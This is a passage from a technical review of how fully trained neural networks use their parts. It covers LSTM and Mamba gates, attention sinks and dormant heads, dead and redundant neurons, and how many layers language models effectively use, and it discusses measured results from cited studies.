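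The experiment doesn't establish that an LSTM must use its input to control when it forgets, because it replaced the gate with f = 1, a value at which the memory never fades. The speech recordings averaged 304 steps, and at the end of one, the cell would still hold everything it had ever written at full strength. With a constant f of 0.95, less than 1 percent of an item would remain after 90 steps. Fixing the gate at 1 therefore removes both forgetting and the input's control over it, and the tasks may have needed only forgetting. A variant with a learned constant below 1 would have separated the two.

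### Freezing signals in state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba allow a more direct test, because an investigator can freeze their gating signals one at a time in a finished model. A Mamba layer splits its input into channels, and each channel keeps a small state whose entries are called modes, 16 of them in the first version and 128 in Mamba-2. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, gives the recurrence for mode i of the first version. Within one channel it is

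xₜ,ᵢ = exp(Δₜ Aᵢ) · xₜ₋₁,ᵢ + Δₜ · Bₜ,ᵢ · uₜ

yₜ = gₜ · (Σᵢ Cₜ,ᵢ · xₜ,ᵢ + D · uₜ)

Here u is the channel's input, y is its output and g is an output gate. D and Aᵢ stay fixed after training, and Aᵢ is a negative number that sets how fast mode i fades. The model computes the write map B, the readout C and the timestep Δ from each token. B sets how strongly the token enters each mode, and C sets how much each mode contributes to the output. A larger Δ makes the mode lose more of its old content and writes the new input more strongly. If Aᵢ is −0.1, a timestep of 0.5 keeps 95 percent of the old content, while a timestep of 5 keeps 61 percent and writes the new input ten times as strongly.

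Bhattacharya first asked whether different texts rely on different modes. Suppose one may keep only half the modes in each channel while the model reads a passage of 1,024 tokens. One can keep those that contributed most on a separate sample of prose, code and technical text, or those that contribute most in the passage itself. The comparison is

ρ = output error with the passage's own best modes ÷ output error with the fixed set

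ρ is close to 1 if the same modes matter in every text, and it falls as the important modes shift from text to text. In the most affected layer of each of eight models, including the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, ρ was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed set caused about twice the error.

Bhattacharya then froze B, C or Δ at its average over the texts and recalculated ρ, reporting results for three of the models but not for Falcon-Mamba. For Mamba-1, the values are medians over the layers where the shift was concentrated. For Mamba-2, they are medians over all layers.

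| Frozen signal | Mamba-1, 130 million parameters | Mamba-2, 130 million | Mamba-2, 780 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Readout C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Timestep Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Freezing the write map removed most of the shift, freezing the readout removed part of it, and freezing the timestep changed almost nothing. A control showed that freezing the write map did more than change the overall strength of the output. Another control kept only the write map live and gave a ρ of 0.87 in Mamba-1. Bhattacharya calls the write map "largely sufficient" on this basis, which seems generous because ρ differed from 1 by 0.30 in the real model and by only 0.13 with the write map alone. More than half of the shift therefore depended on the other signals as well.

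The finding about the timestep is narrow. All the modes of a channel share one timestep, which scales the writing to all of them equally and can favor one over another only through their different rates of fading, so it was never well suited to selecting modes. It could still control when the whole channel stores and forgets, which ρ does not measure. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre et al., 2026) emphasizes that the same signal makes a Mamba layer both forget faster and write more strongly, so old content clears as new content arrives. In the paper's tests on artificial sequences, gating and fast forgetting helped recall. The freezing experiment measured ρ and not the accuracy of the model's predictions, so it leaves open whether Mamba could work well with a constant timestep.

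This shift makes it harder to shrink the state without hurting predictions. Bhattacharya removed half the modes of the smallest Mamba-1 model and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for which lower is better. Perplexity rose from 12.4 to 14.2 with the best fixed set of modes, and to 52.5 when the timestep's activity determined which modes to keep. When the modes were chosen using the test passage itself, perplexity was 11.8, slightly better than with all modes. That method is unusable in practice because it reads the text before predicting it, and choosing the modes from the first half of a passage gave only about a quarter of the benefit on the second half. The model could therefore do without about half its state on any one passage, but which half depended on the text.

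### An output gate in a very small model

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention although it carries little information. Attending to the sink lets the head output almost nothing. A gate on the head's output can have the same effect, and in Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model, such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

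In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) put the same kind of gate into a model of about one million parameters. They trained it to find a value hidden among filler symbols and, with less weight, to predict every next symbol. Training lasted 1,500 steps, or about 2.3 million symbols. Over three runs of each design, the first token's average share of attention was 0.316 without the gate and 0.261 with it. The three runs without the gate differed only in their random seeds but gave 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. One run with the gate had a larger sink than two of the runs without it. The 0.055 difference between the averages is small compared with that spread, and Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

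They attribute the missing effect to the gate never learning to close. Its average value was 0.686 in the small model, compared with 0.116 in the large one, so every head kept writing at every position. This is plausible, but an average can't show whether the gate responded to its input. The gate did roughly halve the largest values in the residual stream, though a constant gate might have done the same. The two models differed in size, training length and data, so the experiment can't show which of these kept the gate open.

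### What an average conceals

Two forget gates can both average 0.95 but retain very different amounts of memory. Suppose the first stays at 0.95, while the second is 1 for 19 tokens and 0 on the twentieth. After 19 tokens, 38 percent of the original memory remains with the first gate and all of it remains with the second. After the twentieth token, 36 percent remains with the first and none with the second.

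The gates of Sparse Delta Memory, a recurrent layer with a very large table of memory slots, show why the distinction matters. In this design, from Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Delta Memory*, each head selects 64 slots for every token and updates each selected slot j by

M[j] ← f · M[j] + b · kⱼ · (v − ṽ)

where f is the forget gate, b the input gate, kⱼ the weight of the slot, v the new value, and ṽ the value that the faded memory currently returns. Subtracting ṽ means that the layer writes only what it doesn't already hold. Cabannes and colleagues recorded both gates while they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The forget gate's average settled near 0.95 early in training, but its minimum, taken over about 21 million tokens at a time, stayed near 0. The input gate averaged about 0.50 and ranged from about 0 to about 1.

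The forget gate's range cannot come only from fixed differences between heads. The model has two forget-gate heads in each layer. If one always stayed near 0, that layer's average could not exceed 0.5, which would bring the average over the five layers down to 0.9 or less. Some tokens must therefore close gates that are usually open, though we can't tell from the minimum how many do. The input gate's figures are weaker evidence of a response to tokens, because one head fixed near 0 and another fixed near 1 would produce the same average and range. Cabannes and colleagues take the wide ranges as a sign that both gates are important, but only an ablation could confirm that.

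Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *SATFormer*, did carry out ablations on their gates. Their transformer gives later layers a shortcut to the first layer's values, the vectors that attention heads mix. In layer n, each head uses

V′ = Vₙ + s · V₁, with s = max(0, x · w)

where Vₙ is the layer's own value for a token, V₁ the first layer's value, x the token's current vector and w a set of learned weights. Each token and each head has its own s, and an s of exactly 0 shuts the shortcut. In the trained model, most heads in the early and middle layers had average gates near zero, while a few heads in later layers opened theirs widely.

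Setting the gates to zero raised perplexity, with a disproportionately large increase in some early layers where the gates were small. Most gates have low averages, but that alone doesn't show that they can be discarded. Replacing the gates with their mean also raised perplexity, as one would expect if their responses to the input mattered. But the mean removed differences between heads as well as between tokens, so a separate constant for each head might have worked nearly as well as the input-dependent gates.

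Comparing SATFormer with a separately trained model leaves the same uncertainty. An earlier design called ResFormer learns one constant per layer for this shortcut, and SATFormer reached a lower validation loss at all four sizes that Gunasekaran and colleagues tested. The difference was 0.026 at 130 million parameters, 0.004 at 760 million and 0.011 at 1.3 billion. They trained each model only once, so the smallest of these differences could be chance, and the larger ones could again come partly from having a value for each head. There is separate evidence that the gates vary from token to token, since in later layers they were higher, on average, for features linked to meaningful word fragments than for features linked to punctuation or code symbols.

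### When does a gate become constant?

Gates can respond to their inputs even in small networks. The highway networks had only about 5,000 weights per layer, and well under a million in total, yet different images opened different gates. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the write map varied with the text. Size may still matter for a particular gate, such as the one on attention outputs, and Rizwan and colleagues' experiment is compatible with that.

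Their result is at least as likely to come from short training. Their models were trained on about 2.3 million symbols, compared with 5 billion tokens for the smallest SATFormer and trillions for the large model with gated attention. How much training a gate needs probably depends on what it does, since the average forget gate in Sparse Delta Memory settled early. Testing the short-training explanation would require training the small gated model for much longer and recording how the gate's mean and variation change.

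In the CIFAR-100 network, the gates whose biases started at −4 became selective, even though most of those biases became more negative during training. A bias of that size therefore doesn't guarantee a constant gate. A strongly negative or positive initial bias should still make learning harder, because of the saturation described earlier, and may delay when the gate begins to respond.

Of the factors that may affect whether trained gates respond to their inputs, the task has the best evidence. An LSTM could do without its input gate or its output gate on chorales but not on speech, and the MNIST network made little use of the gates in its middle layers. The information a gate receives also matters. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent models whose gates receive only the current token with models whose gates receive only the stored state. The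 token-gated models were better at copying selected tokens and ignoring the rest, a task in which the token itself largely determines whether to store it. The state-gated models were better at recalling which token had followed an earlier trigger.

Zattra and colleagues prove that, in models that store a single number, a gate that sees only the current token can't solve the recall task in every case, even with three possible tokens and sequences of five. They also prove that a gate that sees the state can solve it for any number of tokens and any length. In their construction, the trigger pushes the state to a large positive value, which opens the gate for the next token, and the gate then stays nearly closed until the end. The proof concerns what these gates can express, not what training finds. Still, it suggests one reason a trained gate might end up constant. If its input lacks the information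 the task requires, a fixed value may be the best that training can find.

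## How many attention heads and neurons do nothing?

Ordinary attention heads have no gate to switch them off, but researchers noticed early that trained models could do without many of them. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues attached an artificial gate to every head of a trained English–Russian translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. They removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked heads by importance and deleted many from finished models without further training, and some layers still worked with a single head.

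Both groups removed the same heads for every input, and the remaining heads may have compensated, especially in the translation model, which received extra training. The removed heads were therefore not necessarily idle. To count idle heads, one needs a way to identify them while the model runs.

### How a head stays silent

Since its attention weights must sum to 1, a head usually stays silent by putting most of its weight on a sink token whose value, the vector that the head reads from it, is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that this arrangement amounts to a gate. If A is the weight on the sink, then

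output ≈ (1 − A) · (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

Let s be the sink's score before the softmax and xⱼ the score of each other token j. The definition of the softmax then gives

1 − A = σ(log Σ exp(xⱼ) − s)

which is a sigmoid gate like those in the previous section. Suppose the sink scores 10 and a thousand other tokens score 0. The sink takes 96 percent of the weight and the implicit gate is at 0.04. If one of the thousand tokens is relevant and scores 14, the gate rises to 0.98 and nearly all of the weight goes to that token. The head therefore switches itself on when it finds a match. Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value to exactly zero, which cost almost no performance.

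The sink is usually the first token because a language model's tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first is the only one that all the others can attend to. Its vector also doesn't depend on the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key, the vector that heads compare with their queries, is unusually short, which should lower its score. But the score also depends on the angle between key and query. The first token's key makes a small angle with most other tokens' queries, and it acts like a constant added to one score.

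In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues used an artificial language with 64 symbols to study how training produces this arrangement. The next symbol usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three "trigger" symbols, it repeats the symbol just before the trigger. In a trained one-layer transformer, the single head attended to the preceding symbol on triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Zeroing the head ruined the copying but left the ordinary predictions unaffected. Zeroing the MLP reduced the ordinary predictions almost to chance, while copying stayed above chance.

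On ordinary symbols the MLP already predicts well, so anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Training therefore moves the head's attention to the start token, which adds the least. Any value the start token still has then disturbs nearly every prediction, so training shrinks that value too. As it shrinks, attending to the start token does even less harm. In a simplified model, Guo and colleagues prove that if the start token's value is small and constant, its attention score grows roughly as ½ log t with training time t. Each doubling of training time adds about 0.35, so growth slows but doesn't stop. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1, the model learned the task without forming a sink.

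OLMo-7B, a language model with publicly released weights from many stages of training, developed similarly. In the layer that Guo and colleagues examined, the share of attention on the start of the text and on full stops rose to between 0.9 and 1, while the value vectors of those tokens shrank.

### Dormant on prose, active on code

A head that is inactive on one input may still be necessary on another. Guo and colleagues found a clear case in head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-2-7B. On Wikipedia text, the head put its weight on the attention sink, and zeroing its output hardly changed the loss. On computer code from GitHub, it attended to other tokens, and zeroing its output raised the loss substantially. They chose this head because it was easy to interpret when it became active, but they report that the activity of many other heads also depends on the kind of text.

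The switch can also happen from one token to the next. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector of any token and the start token has the smallest. The head's average output over a page of text with few apostrophes would therefore be close to zero.

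Some heads seem to stop contributing during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, in three models with about a billion active parameters, using up to ten checkpoints per model. In Pythia 1B, three heads that did this early in training later became sink heads. Zeroing them together lowered accuracy on a synthetic copying test by 10.2 points when they first formed, but had no harmful effect at the end of training. One head in another model, OLMoE, followed the same course. A different OLMoE head also lost the copying pattern but began finding the earlier occurrence, an intermediate step of the same task, and zeroing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

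In these models, every head that became a sink remained one at all later checkpoints. But the evidence that the three heads fell out of use is limited to copying. They might have become useful for something else, and final accuracy on the test was only 4 or 5 percent, so a loss would be hard to measure.

### Removing every head that looks inactive

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies whole models rather than single heads. It compares twelve scores that might identify an inactive head. Six are in the table, and the other six are those same scores divided by their average across the head's layer.

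| Score | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low, meaning that a few tokens receive most of the weight |
| Length of the first token's value | Low |
| Average length of all tokens' values | Low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output | Low |

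They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they scored every head, zeroed those beyond a threshold, and recorded the answer, so the set of zeroed heads could change with every question. They tried seven thresholds, aimed at removing up to 30 percent of the heads, and looked for the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original model's.

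That share averaged 4.61 percent with first-token attention and 12.18 percent with the best other score for each model. Across models, the best result ranged from 5.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6 percent in a version of OLMo-2. The difference between the averages somewhat overstates the advantage of the new scores, because the larger figure uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. But one of them, the average output length relative to the layer, was the best for eight of the 14 models and among the top three for 13, so it would have done well if chosen in advance.

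Attention weights alone can mislead about which heads are inactive, because a head's output also depends on the values. Suppose the first token's value is zero in two heads. One head puts 0.9 of its weight on that token and 0.1 on a token whose value has length 20, so its output has length 2. The other puts only 0.1 on the first token and spreads the rest over tokens whose values have length 0.5, so its output has length at most 0.45. The first-token score would mark the head with the larger output as inactive and miss the one with the smaller output.

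The first-token score also depends heavily on the test set. To mark 15 percent of the heads of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The marked heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. For relative output length, the two thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, and the marked heads were in nearly the same layers on both tests.

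The measured share of sink heads is often much higher than 12 percent. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on average. These made up 46 percent of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. Xu counted between 58 and 81 percent in the three smaller models at the end of training, but used a looser criterion. On a 256-token sequence, a head can meet it by giving the first token only about a tenth of its attention.

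In Llama-3.1-8B, 46 percent of heads are strong sinks by Barbero and colleagues' measure, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove at most 17 percent of heads on a given question before accuracy fell noticeably. Many sink heads therefore still contribute something, either through the attention they give to tokens other than the sink or on the few tokens where they become active. Small contributions from many heads can also add up.

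The 12 percent figure depends on the kind of test used, which ignores any loss of margin that leaves the answer unchanged. Fine-tuning barely changed the distributions of the scores, yet it raised the share of removable heads from 8 to about 19 percent in OLMo-2 and lowered it from 17 to 11 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The figure evidently depends on how firmly a model answers the questions as well as on how many heads are quiet. It also leaves out heads that write a large constant vector, because the test sets a head's output to zero. Freezing the output at its mean would reveal them.

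### Giving each head a real gate

If heads use sinks because they lack an off switch, giving them one should make the sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of their 15-billion-parameter model with and without an output gate, each on 400 billion tokens. The gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 percent. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Extra heads with as many parameters as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

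Two of their variants help explain the result. In one, the gate could move only between 0.5 and 1, so it never closed. The first token kept 45.1 percent of the attention, almost as much as without a gate, and perplexity was 5.900. In the other, each gate was a learned constant that ignored the input. The first token kept 36.4 percent, and perplexity was 5.917. This suggests that sinks largely disappear only if the gate can both close and respond to the token. The small models in the previous section also fit this pattern, since their gates stayed mostly open and their sinks remained.

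The constant gate still achieved about 40 percent of the improvement in perplexity. Multiplying by a fixed number is linear, and the next matrix could absorb it, so a constant gate adds no function that the model couldn't already compute. Its benefit must come from easier training or from chance differences between runs, rather than from the added nonlinearity between two matrices that Qiu and colleagues suggest.

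Qiu and colleagues did not test what idle heads do once the gate is added, so their results don't show that it frees those heads for useful work. The gate is mostly closed, so it still suppresses most of the heads' output, as the sink did before. Better retrieval from long texts is at most indirect evidence. On a long-context test at 32,000 tokens, the length on which they had trained both models, the gated version scored 79.8 and the ungated version 79.5. The gated model was far ahead, at 58.8 against 31.7, only after they had extended both to 128,000 tokens by a method that needs no further training.

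Fu and colleagues measured each head's average gate, using 1 − A where a head had no explicit gate, in Llama-3.1-8B, the sink-free GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, which has gated attention. In all three, some heads were far more open than others. In their own training runs, the imbalance grew fastest with explicit gates, presumably because a gate is available from the first step, while a sink has to form before it can silence a head. Removing the sink therefore doesn't by itself spread the work more evenly across heads.

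They then added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the average gates within a layer become more unequal:

penalty = λ · Σ H · (standard deviation ÷ mean)²

where H is the number of heads in a layer, the sum runs over layers, and λ sets the strength. They trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with ordinary attention, with a learned sink and with gates. The penalty improved the average over ten benchmarks in all nine comparisons, by between 0.15 and 1.40 points. The smallest of these gains could be chance, but the loss on held-out text also fell every time.

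This is the best available evidence that heads left idle by ordinary training could have done something useful, but the benefit is small. The penalty equalizes how far the gates open, not how much the heads contribute, so a head could satisfy it by opening its gate and writing very little. The results also suggest that balancing the heads matters more than gating them, at least in small models. At 2 billion parameters, ordinary attention with the penalty reached a held-out loss of 0.7198 bits per byte, against 0.7197 for gated attention with the penalty and 0.7232 for gated attention without it.

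### What silence is good for

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they prevent "over-mixing". Attention averages information across tokens, and over many layers this makes the tokens' vectors increasingly alike until the model can no longer tell them apart. The paper's main theorem bounds how strongly a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound sums the contributions of all routes between the two tokens through the layers, where each contribution is the product of the attention weights along the route. A route through three layers with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.125. If sinks absorb most of the attention and reduce the weights to 0.05, it contributes 0.000125.

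The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In models with 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token sequences and common after training on much longer ones, although every model saw the same total number of tokens. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the prediction about size. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token than with it.

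In a small model that had always seen a start token during training, removing the token reduced the share of sink heads from 91 percent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Zeroing a dormant head barely changes its output, but removing its sink forces the head to spread its weight over ordinary tokens and write their values into the residual stream. The higher loss doesn't establish that this over-mixing caused the damage, however, because the model had never seen text without a start token. Another model, trained without a fixed start token, used whatever token came first as its sink and reached a loss of 2.70.

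The gated models narrow the disagreement. They have almost no sinks and perform better, so sinks aren't necessary for good performance, even on long texts. But their gates are mostly closed, which is what one would expect if heads need some way to write nothing. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) adds indirect support for this need. It traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position signal, and the weights that produce the keys. Removing the constant cut attention to the first position from 0.56 to 0.25, and giving the first position the second one's position signal cut it to 0.02. Other architectures lack one or another of these parts and still develop sinks. Training therefore produces sinks by several routes, which would be surprising if they were merely a side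 effect of one design.

### Silent neurons and dead neurons

Neurons can be inactive in a simpler way than heads can. Many older networks use the ReLU function, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron with a negative input contributes nothing on that token. A neuron is dead if this happens on every token.

To count the neurons that do nothing, an investigator has to record whether each neuron was active on any token. The average share of neurons active per token isn't enough. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 5 percent are active on a typical token. Each neuron might respond to its own 5 percent of tokens, in which case the model needs all 1,000, or 50 neurons might be active all the time and the other 950 never.

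In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis looked for neurons that never activate in OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Such "dead" neurons tend to stay dead during training, because ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs and so passes no gradient to the neuron's weights. A dead neuron can recover only if earlier layers change and give it different inputs. Some neurons that were dead on the text examined may still activate on other text.

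The OPT figure doesn't carry over directly to current models. Many open models now use MLP layers with a smooth gating function, in which hardly any neuron outputs exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent, and the count depends on that threshold.

A layer can also waste capacity while all its neurons are active. If a layer receives vectors of 1,000 numbers, but on real data these vectors vary in only 350 independent directions, the weights for the other 650 directions have no effect. *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) measures the share of directions that the data and the weights use together. In vision transformers trained on labeled images, the average layer used 35 percent in the base-sized model and 20 percent in the large one. Self-supervised pre-training, in which a model learns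 from images without labels, raised the share to as much as 70 percent. The unused share therefore depends partly on training, and a more demanding task can put much of it to use.

### Do wider networks just add spare parts?

Casper and colleagues, in *Frivolous Units* (2021), argued that widening an image network mostly adds neurons it doesn't need. They found that wider networks had more neurons whose removal hardly changes the output, and more neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of other neurons' activities. When they deleted neurons at random, wider networks could lose a larger share before their answers changed.

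Redundant neurons of this sort are active. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained simple classifiers on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image network. With 20 percent of the neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, was within 5 percent of the accuracy with all of them. A classifier could lose 90 percent of the neurons and keep 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but to keep that much on a set of 102 kinds of flowers, it could lose only 20 percent. These experiments measure how much information the neurons share. They don't show that the original network would work with the other neurons deleted, because each subset got a newly trained classifier.

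If widening a network only added parts it didn't need, the number of weights it needs would stay the same. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on small image classifiers in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*. After training, they deleted the smallest weights in each layer, 2 percent at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5 percent. They call the remaining weights the core. The table gives the core as a percentage of all weights, next to the percentage expected if the core had stayed the same size as in the standard network.

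| Network | Standard width | Widest version | Widest version if the core had not grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 times as wide | 43.3 | 32.2 | 6.0 |
| Convolutional (Adam optimizer), twice as wide | 43.0 | 36.4 | 11.0 |
| Convolutional (Adagrad optimizer), twice as wide | 29.3 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| ResNet, twice as wide | 53.1 | 54.4 | 26.4 |

In every case the core grew as fast as the network, or almost as fast. The core of the widest fully connected network has about 620,000 weights, more than the whole network at twice the standard width. Casper and colleagues found that the necessary share of a network falls with width. This holds for some of these networks, but the share falls far too little to keep the core the same size.

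The task doesn't need 620,000 weights, since the narrowest fully connected network had about 24,000 in total and trained to the same loss. Wide networks apparently spread a solution across the weights they have, so deleting weights without retraining measures how far the solution has spread, not how small it could be. It is less clear whether the additional weights only duplicate work. Schoots and colleagues found signs that fully connected networks of different widths learn substantially different functions, which may account for some of the growth.

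## Do language models use all their layers?

Deleting one layer from a residual network usually doesn't ruin the computation in the layers after it, because they still receive the sum of the other earlier layers' contributions. Andreas Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that such a network behaves like an ensemble of relatively shallow ones. Information can pass through or skip each of n layers, which gives 2ⁿ routes of different lengths, and deleting one layer leaves half of them intact. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half the layers of a language model with little effect on its MMLU score, although its performance on math suffered.

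In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining. Deleting a late layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, hardly changed the MMLU score and sometimes raised it. They observe that late layers contribute much less than early ones, and call this the "curse of depth".

MMLU is an easy test to keep passing after layers are deleted, because the model only has to pick one of four options. Solving a math problem in writing takes many correct tokens in a row. If a deletion lowers the chance of a correct token from 0.99 to 0.97, a model that must get 100 tokens right succeeds 5 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. Such small losses may be why math scores fell when MMLU scores did not.

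A model's effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to its computation. This number depends on what counts as a substantial contribution, and the available measures give different results.

### Late layers mostly serve the current token

The most detailed study, by Csordás and colleagues, mainly examined Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of its results come from only ten GSM8K problems. The researchers divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

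The contributions changed direction at about the same depth. Through much of the first half, a layer's contribution had a negative cosine similarity with the stream, so the layer partly erased what was already there. In the second half the similarity turned positive, so the layers mainly strengthened directions already present.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

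change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is the later layer's normal contribution and c′ is its contribution after the skip. Skipping an early layer disrupted many later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it. Yet the late layers affected the model's output probabilities about as much as the early ones did. They are important for predicting the next token, but they work largely independently of one another.

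A variant of this experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on the later tokens' computations, except for a few special layers at the very top. It also changed the predictions for those tokens much less than skipping an early layer did.

Part of this decline follows from the architecture. A layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in a higher layer. The output of layer 79 can reach them only through layer 80, and the output of layer 80 only through the token that the model generates. But a layer just past the middle has almost 40 layers above it that could carry its output to later tokens, so the architecture doesn't explain why its influence is already so low.

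A layer can therefore be underused but not safe to remove. A late layer may be almost unnecessary while the model reads a prompt but still be needed at the last token, where the model chooses the next word. Someone who measured only each layer's effect on later tokens would conclude that half the network is idle, but deleting that half would damage every prediction.

Csordás and colleagues examined the second half with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. These early predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the layers stopped influencing later tokens, so the second half seems to refine the probabilities for the next token. Csordás and colleagues consider this a wasteful use of half the model, since most applications need only the few most likely words. But such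 refinement directly lowers the training loss. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss on that token by 0.18, whether or not the most likely token changes.

Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters behaved the same way. The effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 family, and Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers contributed less to the stream than its late ones, and it began to combine information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. Transformers with very similar designs can divide computation among their layers quite differently.

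### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solved a problem in successive steps, each step would depend on the one before, so later steps would have to happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by replacing the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, at one layer after another. The replacement stops affecting the output once the remaining layers no longer use that token. On an arithmetic problem, replacing any token affected the output until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps were not used in deeper layers than the tokens for earlier steps.

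They also computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e for later tokens:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

In an 80-layer model whose layers all mattered equally, d would be 40.5. If the second 40 layers mattered only a tenth as much as the first 40, d would be 24.1. The score d did not rise with the difficulty of problems from the MATH dataset or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. The experiments used 20 examples for each level.

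This result is compatible with some kinds of step-by-step computation. A model can add eight numbers in three rounds, by adding pairs and then pairs of sums, so a longer problem needn't take many more layers. It can also work out a partial result at an early token and read it later through attention. The score averages over several positions in an answer, and many tokens in an answer take little reasoning.

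Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated effective depth in three ways. The first estimate is the layer at which the contributions' cosine similarity with the residual stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final one. The second is the layer at which the divergence between the two predictions falls below half its maximum, and the third is the layer at which their five most likely tokens first overlap by more than 30 percent. The table gives each estimate for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, as a percentage of the model's layers.

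| Parameters | Layers | Similarity turns positive | Divergence has halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75 | 82 | 86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75 | 93 | 96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73 | 92 | 95 |

By the first measure, the number of effective layers grows from 21 to 47, but their share of the network stays around 70 percent. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more layers that do little. The two smallest models have the same number of layers and the same number of effective layers by this measure, which suggests the number of effective layers follows depth more closely than parameter count.

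The logit-lens measures give a very different result. In the largest model, the early prediction's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by less than 30 percent until layer 61 of 64. Judged by this measure alone, the model needs almost every layer to form its prediction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence measure gave 7 percent on GSM8K but 75 and 89 percent on two other tests. The logit lens can also miss a prediction that the model already holds in a form the final step can't decode.

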